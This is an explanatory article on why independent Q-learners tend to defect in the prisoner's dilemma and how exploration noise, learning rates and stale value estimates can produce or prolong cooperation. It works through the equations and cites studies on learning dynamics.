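# Why reinforcement learners defect in social dilemmas, and how noise and learning dynamics can make them cooperate

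## Social dilemmas, reinforcement learning and limits on rationality

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trying actions and tracking the rewards that follow. Biologists and psychologists also use it as a model of how animals and people learn from experience. When several such agents share an environment, each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and the agents can face a social dilemma, in which each gains by defecting even though all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Overfishing and price wars between sellers are familiar examples, although customers lose when sellers cooperate to keep prices high.

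Much of the research on learning in social dilemmas concerns independent learners, which learn only from their own experience and treat other agents as part of the environment. An independent learner does not model the other agents, and their rewards do not count toward its own. Whether two such learners come to cooperate depends on details of the learning process that look minor at first. The simplest setting in which to see their effect is a game with two players and two moves.

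### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners that gave the game its name. Each player either cooperates or defects, without knowing the other's choice. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
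| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters: T = 5 for defecting on a cooperator, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Most definitions also require 2R > T + S, so that two players earn more by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. Several studies use a special case, the donation game, in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other a larger benefit b, so T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c.

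If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. Defecting is better by 1 + p, which is between 1 and 2 points for any p, so game theorists say that it dominates. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry points out that the argument for defecting requires only that each player know its own payoffs. Cooperating in a single round is therefore an error, but two players who both make it get 3 points each, instead of the 1 each they would get by reasoning correctly.

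### Repetition and memory

Repeating the game changes this only under certain conditions. If both players know which round is the last, they defect in it because there are no later rounds for their choice to affect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, people play long games of known length much as they play open-ended ones, except in the final few rounds. The argument also assumes that each player is certain the other is rational. If a player believes there is even a small chance that the other will not always defect, cooperating frequently can be the rational choice.

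The calculation is different in an open-ended game. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight from 0 to 1 that a player gives to reward one round later. γ can represent either impatience or the chance that the game continues, with little difference to the mathematics. Suppose the other player cooperates as long as both cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. Cooperating with this partner forever is worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ). Defecting forever brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 the totals are 30 and 14. At γ = 0.2 they are 3.75 and 5.25, and they are equal at γ = 0.5. A player who cares enough about later rounds does better by cooperating, but only because the partner remembers the previous round. Against a partner with no memory, a player's move has no effect on the partner's later moves, so defection still dominates.

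Cooperation is therefore possible in the repeated game, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because nothing beats defecting against a partner who always defects. The folk theorem shows that players who are patient enough can sustain almost any level of mutual cooperation, from none to all, in some Nash equilibrium. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that this abundance of equilibria makes cooperation possible but leaves the outcome undetermined. To predict where a pair of learners ends up, one has to follow the learning itself as well as analyse the equilibria.

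### Q-learning

The learning rule at the centre of this research is Q-learning. The learner keeps a table of Q-values, one for each action in each state. A Q-value is a running estimate of the long-run reward from taking that action in that state. After every round the learner corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a the action just taken, r the reward and s′ the next state. The term max Q(s′, ·) is the highest Q-value in the next state. The target, r + γ max Q(s′, ·), is a new estimate of the action's value. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target.

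Suppose a learner has no memory of past rounds, so it is always in the same state, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.8. It currently values cooperation at 10 and defection at 9. It defects, the other player cooperates, and the reward is 5. The target is 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 13, which is 4 above the old estimate. The learner adds a tenth of that difference, raising the value of defection from 9 to 9.4. If the other player had defected, the reward would have been 1 and the target 1 + 8 = 9, so the value of defection would not have changed. Importantly, the learner gets no new evidence about an action it doesn't try, so the value of cooperation stays at 10 in both cases.

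Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, interpret the learning rate α as how much past experience a player discards. At α = 0.1, an estimate keeps about 35% of its weight after ten updates (0.9¹⁰), while at α = 1 the newest target replaces it immediately. The discount factor γ sets the scale of the Q-values. At γ = 0.8, a reward of 3 in every round has a discounted total of 15, and a reward of 1 in every round has a discounted total of 5.

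A learner can remember the previous round if its state records what both players did. The state then has four possible values, and the learner keeps eight Q-values instead of two. If it always chooses the action with the higher Q-value, it follows one of 16 strategies, such as "cooperate only if both cooperated last time", and two learners can form 256 pairs of strategies. Studies of learned reciprocity usually give learners this one-round memory.

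*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) uses Expected SARSA, a variant of Q-learning that replaces the highest next value with an average of the next values, weighted by how likely the learner is to take each action. The two rules differ little when the learner seldom picks the lower-rated action.

### Two ways of choosing

A learner that always takes the action it currently rates best might never discover that another is better, so learners have to explore. The two common exploration rules behave differently.

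In ε-greedy choice, the learner picks uniformly at random from all actions, including the best-rated one, with probability ε, called the exploration rate. Otherwise it takes the best-rated action. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the higher-rated action 95% of the time, regardless of how far apart the ratings are.

Boltzmann choice, also known as softmax, depends on the size of the lead. With two actions, the probability of cooperating is

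1 / (1 + exp[(Q(D) − Q(C)) / τ])

where C and D stand for cooperating and defecting, and the temperature τ sets how evenly the learner chooses despite different Q-values. (Some authors use β = 1/τ, the "intensity of choice".) The table gives the probability of cooperating before and after the update worked out above, and for a learner with the opposite ranking.

| Lead of cooperation, Q(C) − Q(D) | ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Boltzmann, τ = 0.1 | Boltzmann, τ = 1 | Boltzmann, τ = 10 |
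|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before the update) | 95% | over 99.9% | 73% | 52% |
| 0.6 (after it) | 95% | 99.8% | 65% | 51% |
| −0.6 (ranking reversed) | 5% | 0.2% | 35% | 49% |

Under ε-greedy choice, behaviour stays the same while the learned action values change gradually, then shifts abruptly when their order changes. Under Boltzmann choice, behaviour changes gradually along with the values. A result proved for one rule therefore need not hold for the other, and Barfuss and Meylahn acknowledge this limit on their own findings, which concern only ε-greedy learners.

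Temperatures are also hard to compare between papers. *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* (Barfuss and Mann, 2021) multiplies each reward by 1 − γ, which puts Q-values on the same scale as single payoffs. At γ = 0.8, this makes every gap between values five times smaller, so a given τ produces much noisier choices than in the version above.

### Why a second learner removes the guarantees

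Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-learning*, proved that a single Q-learner's estimates converge with probability one to the optimal values, provided the learner keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks in a suitable way. The proof assumes a stationary environment, where a given action in a given state always has the same odds of leading to each reward and each next state.

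A partner who is also learning breaks that assumption. Suppose a short-sighted agent (γ = 0) faces a partner who cooperates 90% of the time. Cooperating is then worth 2.7 on average and defecting 4.6. After enough rounds the agent has learned both values and nearly always defects. The partner, doing badly, adapts and cooperates only 10% of the time, which lowers the true values to 0.3 and 1.4. Since the agent mostly defects, its estimate for defection soon drops towards 1.4, but its estimate for cooperation, which it rarely tests, stays near 2.7. The agent now rates cooperation above defection, although defection always has the higher payoff in this game. Once the agent acts on that rating, the partner's environment changes too.

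Researchers call this the moving-target problem. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses that the movement is structured, rather than random noise that a learner could average away, because it comes from the other agent's learning, which responds to the first agent's behaviour. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) shows that in the prisoner's dilemma the two agents can keep adapting to each other indefinitely without settling.

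Independent learners may fail to converge outside a few special settings, but they often perform satisfactorily in practice even without that guarantee (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, sort the responses to this problem by sophistication: an algorithm can ignore the other agents' learning, forget old data faster, respond to particular types of opponent, build a model of the opponent, or reason about what the opponent believes. Independent Q-learning ignores the other agents' learning, so it takes little computation to run with many agents and is a good test of how much cooperation can arise without any understanding of others.

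### Limits on rationality

All these learners fall short of the perfectly rational player of game theory. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon argued for replacing that ideal with behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry). The term bounded rationality now covers many departures from the ideal. For learners in social dilemmas, it helps to distinguish four of them, because they correspond to different parts of the algorithm and one may increase cooperation while another reduces it.

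The most visible limit on rationality is noisy choice. The learner sometimes takes an action it rates lower, and ε or τ controls how often. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) describes agents as preferring higher-valued actions while still trying the alternatives. If two players both choose by the Boltzmann rule and each correctly allows for the other's noise, they are at a logit equilibrium, a version of the Nash equilibrium with noisy choices. Exploration itself gives cooperation no payoff advantage and only ensures that agents keep trying it.

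A learner is usually called myopic when it has a low discount factor, γ. Wolfe and Plotkin also use the word for learners that know which small change of strategy would raise their payoff fastest, and make that change without looking further. Such a learner may consider the whole future of a repeated game but assume that its partners will keep their present strategies, ignoring that they are learning too. The two kinds of myopia are independent, so a high γ does not make a learner account for its partners' learning.

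"Short memory" is ambiguous in a similar way. It can mean that the state records few past moves, which limits the strategies a learner can express. It can also mean that a high learning rate wipes out old rewards, which affects how reliable the learner's estimates are. A learner with no memory of past moves may well have a very long memory of past payoffs.

An independent learner has imperfect information from the start, since it knows neither the payoff table nor the other agent's strategy. Barfuss and Mann distinguish uncertainty about what will happen, about the present state of the world and about what others will do. They also give an example of how limits interact. An agent had to find its way across a small grid to a reward. When it could see exactly where it was, it did best by looking far ahead (a high discount factor) and exploring little. When it could sense only whether there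 were walls to its east and west, it earned more by exploring more and looking less far ahead. The task involved a single agent and no social dilemma, but the result is a reason not to assume that repairing one limit helps while the others remain.

### Four things called noise

Noisy choice is only one source of randomness in these systems, and "noise" often refers to different things in papers that report that "noise promotes cooperation". Barfuss and Meylahn distinguish four sources of randomness.

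| Source | What varies at random | What controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | The learner's own action | ε or τ |
| Noisy payoffs | The reward for a given pair of actions | Size and shape of the shocks |
| Misperception | What the learner sees of the other's move or of its surroundings | Error rate |
| Intrinsic fluctuations | The sample of play behind an update | Number of rounds per update |

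When payoffs are noisy, cooperation depends on the type of noise as well as the amount. Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which Lévy noise, which has occasional very large shocks, raised cooperation among reinforcement learners, while ordinary bell-shaped noise did not.

Misperception matters most to agents that react to one another, because a defection they observe may not have been intended. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) analyzes an agent that infers its partner's intentions by Bayes' rule. Let e be the chance that the observed move is the opposite of the intended one, and p the agent's prior belief that the partner means to cooperate. After the agent sees a defection, the probability that the partner meant to cooperate is ep / [ep + (1 − e)(1 − p)]. With e = 0.1 and p = 0.95, this is 68%, and the agent should treat the defection as a slip. With p = 0.8, it is 31%.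 The probability exceeds 50% when p > 1 − e. A Q-learner does not infer intentions and learns only from the move it observes. Its partner's exploration also appears to it as defections, even though these reflect no settled preference.

Intrinsic fluctuations, the least familiar of the four, arise because agents learn from finite samples of play and not from exact averages. Against a partner who cooperates half the time, defecting yields a payoff of 5 or 1, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. A learner that updates after each round reacts to the 5 or the 1. If it instead averages 100 such payoffs before updating, its estimate typically misses the mean by about 0.2, and with 10,000 payoffs by about 0.02. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive the same scaling for Q-learning, where fluctuations shrink as one over the square root of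 the batch size, the number of samples behind each update. In the limit of an infinite batch, the fluctuations vanish and agents learn from exact averages, which researchers call deterministic learning dynamics.

A deterministic model of ε-greedy learners removes chance fluctuations but keeps exploration, since the agents still choose at random with probability ε. But if neither agent explores, payoffs are fixed and perception is perfect, the fluctuations disappear too, because play is predictable. Experiments that vary only ε are hard to interpret partly because they change both how often agents err and how noisy their feedback is.

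### Do independent learners cooperate?

Researchers disagree about whether independent learners can cooperate without being designed to. Barfuss and Meylahn say they can. Their two learners, with one-round memory, a high discount factor and little exploration, started from 1,000 random sets of Q-values and eventually cooperated almost always. The review by Zheng and colleagues also reports that cooperation emerges when players retain their experience and value the future, but that defection takes over when they ignore experience or become short-sighted.

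However, Wolfe and Plotkin cite several experiments in which learning agents frequently ended in a non-cooperative outcome. Many researchers have concluded that agents need to be specially designed to cooperate, for instance by including a share of the group's payoff in their rewards or by having them anticipate how others will learn.

Part of the conflict comes from comparing different kinds of learners. Wolfe and Plotkin observe that the studies reporting failure often let an agent learn only a single probability of cooperating, so it cannot reward or punish others. Researchers also disagree about what counts as learning to cooperate. Geng and colleagues find that ε-greedy learners can cooperate most of the time in games without memory, but attribute this to insufficient exploration and biased estimates, because defection remains the better action throughout. In their view, agents have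 learned to cooperate only if cooperation has become the more profitable choice. That is a sensible standard for judging whether cooperation will last, but an observer who saw only the agents' moves could not apply it.

Stopping an experiment too early can also hide cooperation that would emerge later, or make temporary cooperation look stable. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that a well-known 1996 study by Sandholm and Crites, which found little cooperation between two learners, used too few rounds and too little exploration for cooperation to appear. Goll and colleagues describe two learners without memory that seemed to have settled on mutual cooperation but abandoned it after about two million rounds.

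## Why learners without memory drift to defection

Two learners with no memory of past rounds can adjust only how often they cooperate, so neither can reward or punish the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, how often they end up cooperating depends mainly on the extra payoff from defecting.

### The payoff gap

Suppose the partner cooperates with probability x. On average, cooperating earns xR + (1 − x)S and defecting earns xT + (1 − x)P. The difference in favour of defecting is

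g(x) = x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S)

T − R is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and P − S is the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector. Both are positive in every prisoner's dilemma, so g(x) is positive whatever the partner does. With the payoff table from the previous section, g(x) = 1 + x.

Defecting always earns more than cooperating, but the gap can grow, shrink or stay constant as the partner cooperates more, depending on the payoffs. In the donation game, the gap equals the cost of cooperating, c, whatever the partner's probability of cooperating, x. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) uses the payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, which make the gap 2 − x, so the advantage of defecting is smallest against a partner who always cooperates.

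### Climbing the payoff slope

The simplest learner that responds to this gap adjusts its probability of cooperating in whichever direction raises its expected payoff, a method known as gradient ascent. Let y be its own probability of cooperating. Its expected payoff is

y[xR + (1 − x)S] + (1 − y)[xT + (1 − x)P]

and the slope of this expression with respect to y is −g(x). The learner therefore lowers y at the rate αg(x), where α is the learning rate, until y reaches zero.

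Two identical learners that start with the same probability of cooperating stay equal, so x describes both. In the table's game, x falls at the rate α(1 + x). If both start at 90% cooperation and α = 0.01, they stop cooperating altogether after about 64 steps, and each one's average payoff falls from 2.89 to 1.

Both learners lose, although each makes only changes that raise its own expected payoff. At x = 0.9, a learner gains 0.019 points per round by cooperating one percentage point less often, and loses 0.031 when its partner does the same. The slope each learner follows includes the gain but not the loss, because the learner does not control its partner's probability of cooperating.

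Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, proved that when two gradient learners play any game with two players and two actions each, their strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium or, if the strategies keep changing, their average payoffs converge to those of a Nash equilibrium. The only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, so the learners' average payoffs there converge to those of mutual defection, which are worse for both players than those of mutual cooperation.

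### From rewards to the replicator equation

Gradient ascent requires the learner to know or estimate the slope of its expected payoff. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, a survey by Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), describes a cruder rule, Cross learning, that needs only the latest reward, which must lie between 0 and 1. After each round, the learner raises the probability of the action it just took by the reward times the gap between that probability and 1, and lowers the other action's probability by the same amount.

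Dividing the table's payoffs by 5 puts them in the required range. Suppose both players cooperate half the time. When the learner cooperates, its average reward is 0.3, so its probability of cooperating rises by an average of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. When it defects, its average reward is 0.6, so that probability falls by an average of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Both actions are reinforced under this rule, but defection is reinforced twice as strongly. Because the learner takes each action half the time, its probability of cooperating falls by an expected 0.075 per round.

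In 1997 Börgers and Sarin proved that Cross learning with very small steps follows the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how the shares of different types in a population change. A type spreads if it earns more than the population average and shrinks if it earns less. For a single learner, the "types" are its two actions and the shares are its probabilities of taking them. Cooperation earns (1 − x)g(x) less than the average, so, with both learners at x and time measured in suitable units,

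dx/dt = −x(1 − x)g(x)

The payoff gap determines whether x rises or falls, as in gradient ascent. The factor x(1 − x) slows this change when x is close to 0 or 1, because a learner that almost never takes an action seldom receives a reward for it. Bloembergen and colleagues show that the same gap appears in six learning rules, including one based on regret for actions not taken, and the rules differ mainly in how they scale it.

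### Adding exploration

A Boltzmann Q-learner chooses according to the difference between its two Q-values, which adds a second force. The steps below follow Kianercy and Galstyan, who analyze a learner that updates its Q-values using only the current reward (γ = 0).

Let L = Q(C) − Q(D) be the lead of cooperation. Under Boltzmann choice, the log-odds of cooperating, ln[x/(1 − x)], equal L/τ. Now suppose the learner averages its rewards over many rounds and then moves both Q-values a small distance towards those averages. Since the averages differ by −g(x), the lead changes at the rate α[−g(x) − L]. Writing L in terms of x gives

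dx/dt = αx(1 − x) { −g(x)/τ − ln[x/(1 − x)] }

The first term in the curly brackets is the replicator equation's pull towards defection, divided by the temperature. The second is the effect of exploration. It is positive when x is below one half and negative when x is above, so it always pushes the learner towards choosing both actions equally often. *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems* (Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts, 2003) introduced this description, in which payoffs select between actions and exploration acts like mutation, keeping the rarer action in use. More recently, in *Mutation-bias learning*, Bauer, West and colleagues worked on a rigorous link between random learning processes and equations of this kind.

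The table below compares the three rules in the game with gap 1 + x when both learners cooperate with the same probability. Speeds are in units of α, and the Cross learning column leaves out the constant from rescaling the rewards.

| Current cooperation, x | Gradient ascent | Cross learning | Boltzmann Q-learning, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | −1.99 | −0.020 | −0.065 |
| 50% | −1.50 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
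| 10% | −1.10 | −0.099 | +0.099 |

Exploration pushes learners toward whichever action is rarer. At 99% cooperation, the rarer action is defection, so exploration speeds up the decline in cooperation. At 50%, exploration has no effect. At 10%, its push toward cooperation outweighs the payoff advantage of defecting, and cooperation rises.

### The logit equilibrium

The two forces balance where the log-odds of cooperating equal −g(x)/τ. For the table's game this means

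x = 1 / (1 + exp[(1 + x)/τ])

This is the logit equilibrium from the previous section, also known as a logit quantal response equilibrium. At τ = 1, a player who expects the partner never to cooperate faces a gap of 1 and cooperates 26.9% of the time. A player who expects the partner to cooperate 26.9% of the time faces a wider gap of 1.269 and cooperates 21.9% of the time. Repeating the calculation gives 22.8%, then 22.7%, where it settles because each player's expectation matches what the other does.

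The Q-learners reach this point without forming expectations about each other. Their average rewards already reflect how often the partner cooperates.

Temperature determines how much cooperation remains. The last column shows what one player would earn by switching to constant defection while the partner kept cooperating at the equilibrium rate.

| Temperature τ | Cooperation | Payoff to each player | Payoff from switching to constant defection |
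|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 0.01% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.29 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 23% | 1.63 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 46% | 2.18 | 2.85 |
| No limit (random choice) | 50% | 2.25 | 3.00 |

Cooperation stays below one half at any finite temperature τ because the exponent (1 + x)/τ is always positive, which makes the denominator larger than 2. Behaviour depends on the size of τ relative to the payoffs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

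Two noisy players at τ = 10 earn more than twice as much as two nearly perfect maximisers because they cooperate by mistake more often. But the last column is higher than the one before it wherever noise is more than negligible, so a player who could reduce its own noise would profit. If both reduced their noise, both would earn close to 1. Noisy choice therefore leaves some cooperation in place but gives neither player a reason to cooperate.

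Another way to describe the balance comes from Kianercy and Galstyan, who show that, against a partner whose behaviour is fixed, the dynamics maximise expected payoff plus τ times the entropy of the learner's choices. Entropy measures how unpredictable the choices are. It is zero for a learner that always does the same thing and about 0.69 for one that tosses a fair coin. At τ = 1, constant defection against the equilibrium partner earns 1.907 and has zero entropy, so its total is 1.907. The equilibrium mixture earns only 1.629, but its entropy of 0.535 brings the total to 2.164. The learner therefore accepts a lower payoff in exchange for more varied choices, which in this game requires cooperating sometimes.

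### Why learning reaches this point

An equilibrium matters little if learning doesn't lead to it. Kianercy and Galstyan show that under the averaged equations, two learners must settle at a resting point and can't keep circling around it, each reacting to what the other did a little earlier. Exploration pulls each learner's log-odds back towards zero at the rate α. If starting points are plotted by the two learners' log-odds, the area of any patch of them therefore shrinks in proportion to exp(−2αt), where t is time. With α = 0.01, about 14% of the area is left after 100 time steps. A closed loop would have to enclose a fixed area, which is impossible if every area shrinks, and more complicated motion would need more than two variables.

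When both learners have the same temperature, the prisoner's dilemma has only one resting point, because defecting is always better whatever the partner does. The learners reach it from any starting point that gives both actions some chance, so early luck with cooperation makes no lasting difference. Several resting points can exist only in games where the better action depends on what the partner does, as when two hunters must decide whether to go after a stag together. In those games, the starting point can determine the outcome.

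The learners approach their final rate of cooperation fairly quickly. If two learners both start out cooperating 90% of the time, with τ = 1 and α = 0.1, and update on exact averages, they cooperate 81% of the time after two updates, 43% after ten, 28% after twenty and 24% after thirty, close to the final 23%.

### Comparison with human choices

People may make similarly noisy choices. Goll and colleagues cite experimental evidence that human decisions sometimes come close to logit equilibria, and Kianercy and Galstyan cite experiments in which monkeys playing a competitive game chose much as a Boltzmann learner would.

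A single one-shot prisoner's dilemma is a weak test of the idea, however, because the temperature is a free parameter. Rearranging the equilibrium condition gives τ = (1 + x)/ln[(1 − x)/x], so some temperature fits any cooperation rate between zero and one half. If 30% of people cooperated in the table's game, for example, the matching temperature would be about 1.53. That fit alone would show little, since people who care about the other player's payoff could produce the same rate. A better test would keep that temperature and change the payoffs. With Kianercy and Galstyan's payoffs, the model would predict about 24% cooperation. A rate reliably above 50% in any one-shot prisoner's dilemma would count against the model at every temperature.

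Kianercy and Galstyan suggest using games with several equilibria to test how people learn. In these games, a small change in exploration can remove a resting point altogether, so they would reveal more about learning than the single-equilibrium games that most experiments had used.

Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared learners with people in open-ended repeated games. He simulated pairs of ε-greedy Q-learners with one-round memory, using learning rates and exploration rates between 0.01 and 0.1, and compared their cooperation rates with those in a large collection of laboratory experiments. The correlations were consistently above 0.8, so the conditions that favour cooperation between these learners also tend to favour it between people. But the correlations don't show that people and learners cooperated equally often, since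 they would be just as high if people cooperated twice as often in every game. More importantly, both the people and the learners could respond to what their partner had just done. The result therefore supports reinforcement learning as a guide to repeated play, but it can't show that noisy choice explains why people cooperate in a single round.

### Why the discount factor drops out

The derivation above assumed γ = 0, but patience makes no difference in these equations. Patient players can do better when their partners remember the previous round.

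Since a learner without memory is always in the same state, the term γ max Q is the same in both targets. If the learner updates both Q-values together, the lead of cooperation changes by

α { [r(C) + γ max Q − Q(C)] − [r(D) + γ max Q − Q(D)] } = α [r(C) − r(D) − L]

where r(C) and r(D) are the average rewards. The discounted terms cancel.

For example, the learner from the previous section has Q-values of 10 for cooperation and 9 for defection, with α = 0.1. If its partner cooperates half the time, the average rewards are 1.5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. With γ = 0.8, the targets are 9.5 and 11, and the new Q-values are 9.95 and 9.2. With γ = 0, the targets are 1.5 and 3, and the new Q-values are 9.15 and 8.4. In both cases, cooperation's lead over defection falls from 1 to 0.75, and Boltzmann choice depends only on this lead.

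A partner without memory does not react to the learner's current action, so the learner can expect the same future payoff whether it cooperates or defects now.

This result depends on how the learner scales its rewards. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2018) scales them by 1 − γ, as Barfuss and Mann do. Future rewards still cancel when the learner compares actions, but the payoff gap shrinks relative to τ. At τ = 1 and γ = 0.8, the learner behaves like one with τ = 5 in the version above and cooperates about 43% of the time instead of 23%. It cooperates more because its choices are noisier relative to the payoffs, not because it is more patient.

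### Which algorithms the equations describe

The γ term cancels only if both Q-values move together. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the value of the action it has just taken. If it cooperates 10% of the time, then in 100 rounds it updates the value of defection about 90 times and the value of cooperation about 10 times. Its estimate for cooperation can lag far behind, and the γ term no longer cancels.

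Goll and colleagues point out that the 2003 derivation assumed simultaneous updates without saying so. Kaisers and Tuyls identified the mismatch in 2010 and changed the algorithm to fit the equations. Their version, frequency-adjusted Q-learning, divides the size of each update by the probability of the action taken, with a cap to prevent very large steps. For the learner that cooperates 10% of the time, a basic step of 0.001 becomes 0.01 after cooperating and about 0.0011 after defecting. Over 100 rounds, ten steps of 0.01 and ninety of 0.0011 each add up to about 0.1, so the learner updates both estimates at the same average rate.

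In the version of batch learning that Barfuss and colleagues analyse, agents play many rounds without changing their behaviour, average the results separately for each action, and then update. How often an agent took an action affects the accuracy of that action's average, but not how far its Q-value moves. In the limit of infinitely large batches, every update includes every action. For a game with a single state, small learning steps then also lead to the equation of Tuyls and colleagues. According to Goll and colleagues, later work found that the infinite-batch equations match actual batch learners well at around 1,000 to 10,000 rounds per update, but not with smaller batches.

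Barfuss and colleagues also take this limit for an actor-critic learner, which stores its action preferences separately from its estimates of how good a state is. Its equation contains the payoff gap but no exploration term, so nothing pulls the log-odds back towards zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, each batch lowers them further and cooperation falls towards zero, even though the learner still chooses by the Boltzmann rule. The 10%, 23% and 46% in the table above therefore require both noisy choice and the fading of old payoff differences from the learner's preferences. This fading happens in Q-learning because each update discards part of the previous estimate. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* restores it in an actor-critic learner by rewarding entropy, which can increase cooperation more when the players' actions also change their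 environment.

The drift to a mostly defecting equilibrium is well established for frequency-adjusted and large-batch Q-learners without memory. Ordinary Q-learners face the same payoff gap, but their uneven updates can keep them cooperating for very long periods or prevent them from settling.

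## Long spells of cooperation between learners without memory

An ordinary Q-learner updates only its estimate for the action it takes. In the prisoner's dilemma, its estimate for defection can therefore become so outdated that it keeps cooperating for millions of rounds, even though defecting would earn a higher reward in every round.

### How an estimate goes stale

Two Boltzmann learners with γ = 0.8, τ = 1 and α = 0.01 play the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. For now, both nearly always cooperate, so the value of cooperating climbs to 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. If the value of defecting is still 5, the discounted total for constant mutual defection, the gap is 10 and each learner defects with probability 1/(1 + e¹⁰), or about once in 22,000 rounds.

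The estimate of 5 for defection is far too low. Defecting once against a cooperator brings 5 immediately, and the target for that update is 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, which is 2 more than the value of cooperating. But a single defection moves the estimate only a hundredth of the way to the target, from 5 to 5.12, and the next defection comes almost 20,000 rounds later on average. If the partner keeps cooperating, the learner needs about 180 defections, spread over roughly 210,000 rounds, before it rates defection higher. The first 20 defections take up more than four fifths of those rounds, because defections become more frequent as the gap between the two estimates narrows.

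The wait depends heavily on how stale the estimate is. If the value of defecting starts at 3 instead of 5, the same calculation gives a wait of about 1.3 million rounds.

The discount factor matters here, although it dropped out of the averaged models in the previous section. With γ = 0, the value of cooperating cannot rise above 3. Even if the estimated value of defecting were 0, the learner would still defect about once in 21 rounds and soon correct that estimate. A higher γ makes all the Q-values larger relative to the temperature, so an estimate that is rarely updated can fall much further below the other.

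The gap can develop on its own when Q-values start low. A learner that begins by cooperating 90% of the time updates the value of cooperating nine times as often as the value of defecting. Both values have a long way to rise, and the value of cooperating rises faster because it is updated more often, even though each defection brings a higher reward. The learner then defects less, so it updates the value of defecting even less often. In the same way, a learner that starts out mostly defecting can get stuck defecting.

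### Weighting updates by how often they happen

Goll and colleagues built this unevenness into a deterministic model. On average, one round changes a Q-value as follows:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α π(a) [ r(a) + γ max Q − Q(a) ]

Here π(a) is the probability that the learner takes action a, and r(a) is the average reward for that action, given how often the partner cooperates. The earlier averaged models leave out the factor π(a), as if the learner updated both values every round.

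Multiplying an update by π(a) does not change where it equals zero, so the new model has the same resting point as the old ones. With the payoffs and temperature above, both learners cooperate about 23% of the time at that point. But the new factor changes how learners approach the point and whether they stay near it. The model also has to track all four Q-values, because the gap between a learner's two values no longer determines how its behaviour will change.

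Goll and colleagues compared the model with runs of the actual algorithm, using γ = 0.8, τ = 1 and α = 0.01. In one run, the learners started with cooperation probabilities of 90% and 70%, and with Q-values centred on zero. They moved quickly to almost complete cooperation and stayed there for about two million steps. Cooperation then collapsed, with one learner defecting nearly all the time and the other cooperating occasionally. Eventually both began to oscillate. The exact times vary between runs because they depend on rare defections, but the model reproduces the sequence and its approximate timescale.

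This kind of cooperation is metastable, meaning that it lasts very long without being a true resting point. When γ = 0.97 and both learners start at 90% cooperation, the model stays at mutual cooperation for longer than any feasible simulation. Mutual cooperation is worth 100 at this γ, so the value of defecting can be tens of points lower than the value of cooperating. A gap of 30 points would make the probability of defecting about 1 in 10 trillion.

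Whether such a phase occurs depends on the starting Q-values. When Goll and colleagues instead started learners with Q-values centred on 25, the discounted total for receiving the top payoff of 5 in every round at γ = 0.8, the long cooperative phases disappeared. Each action then yields less than its Q-value, so taking it lowers that value and makes the other action more attractive. The learner therefore keeps trying both actions and updates both estimates regularly.

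An observer who recorded only the learners' moves would have no warning that the cooperation was about to end. Goll and colleagues therefore recommend tracking every Q-value, because a slow rise in the value of defecting may be visible long before the learners change their behaviour.

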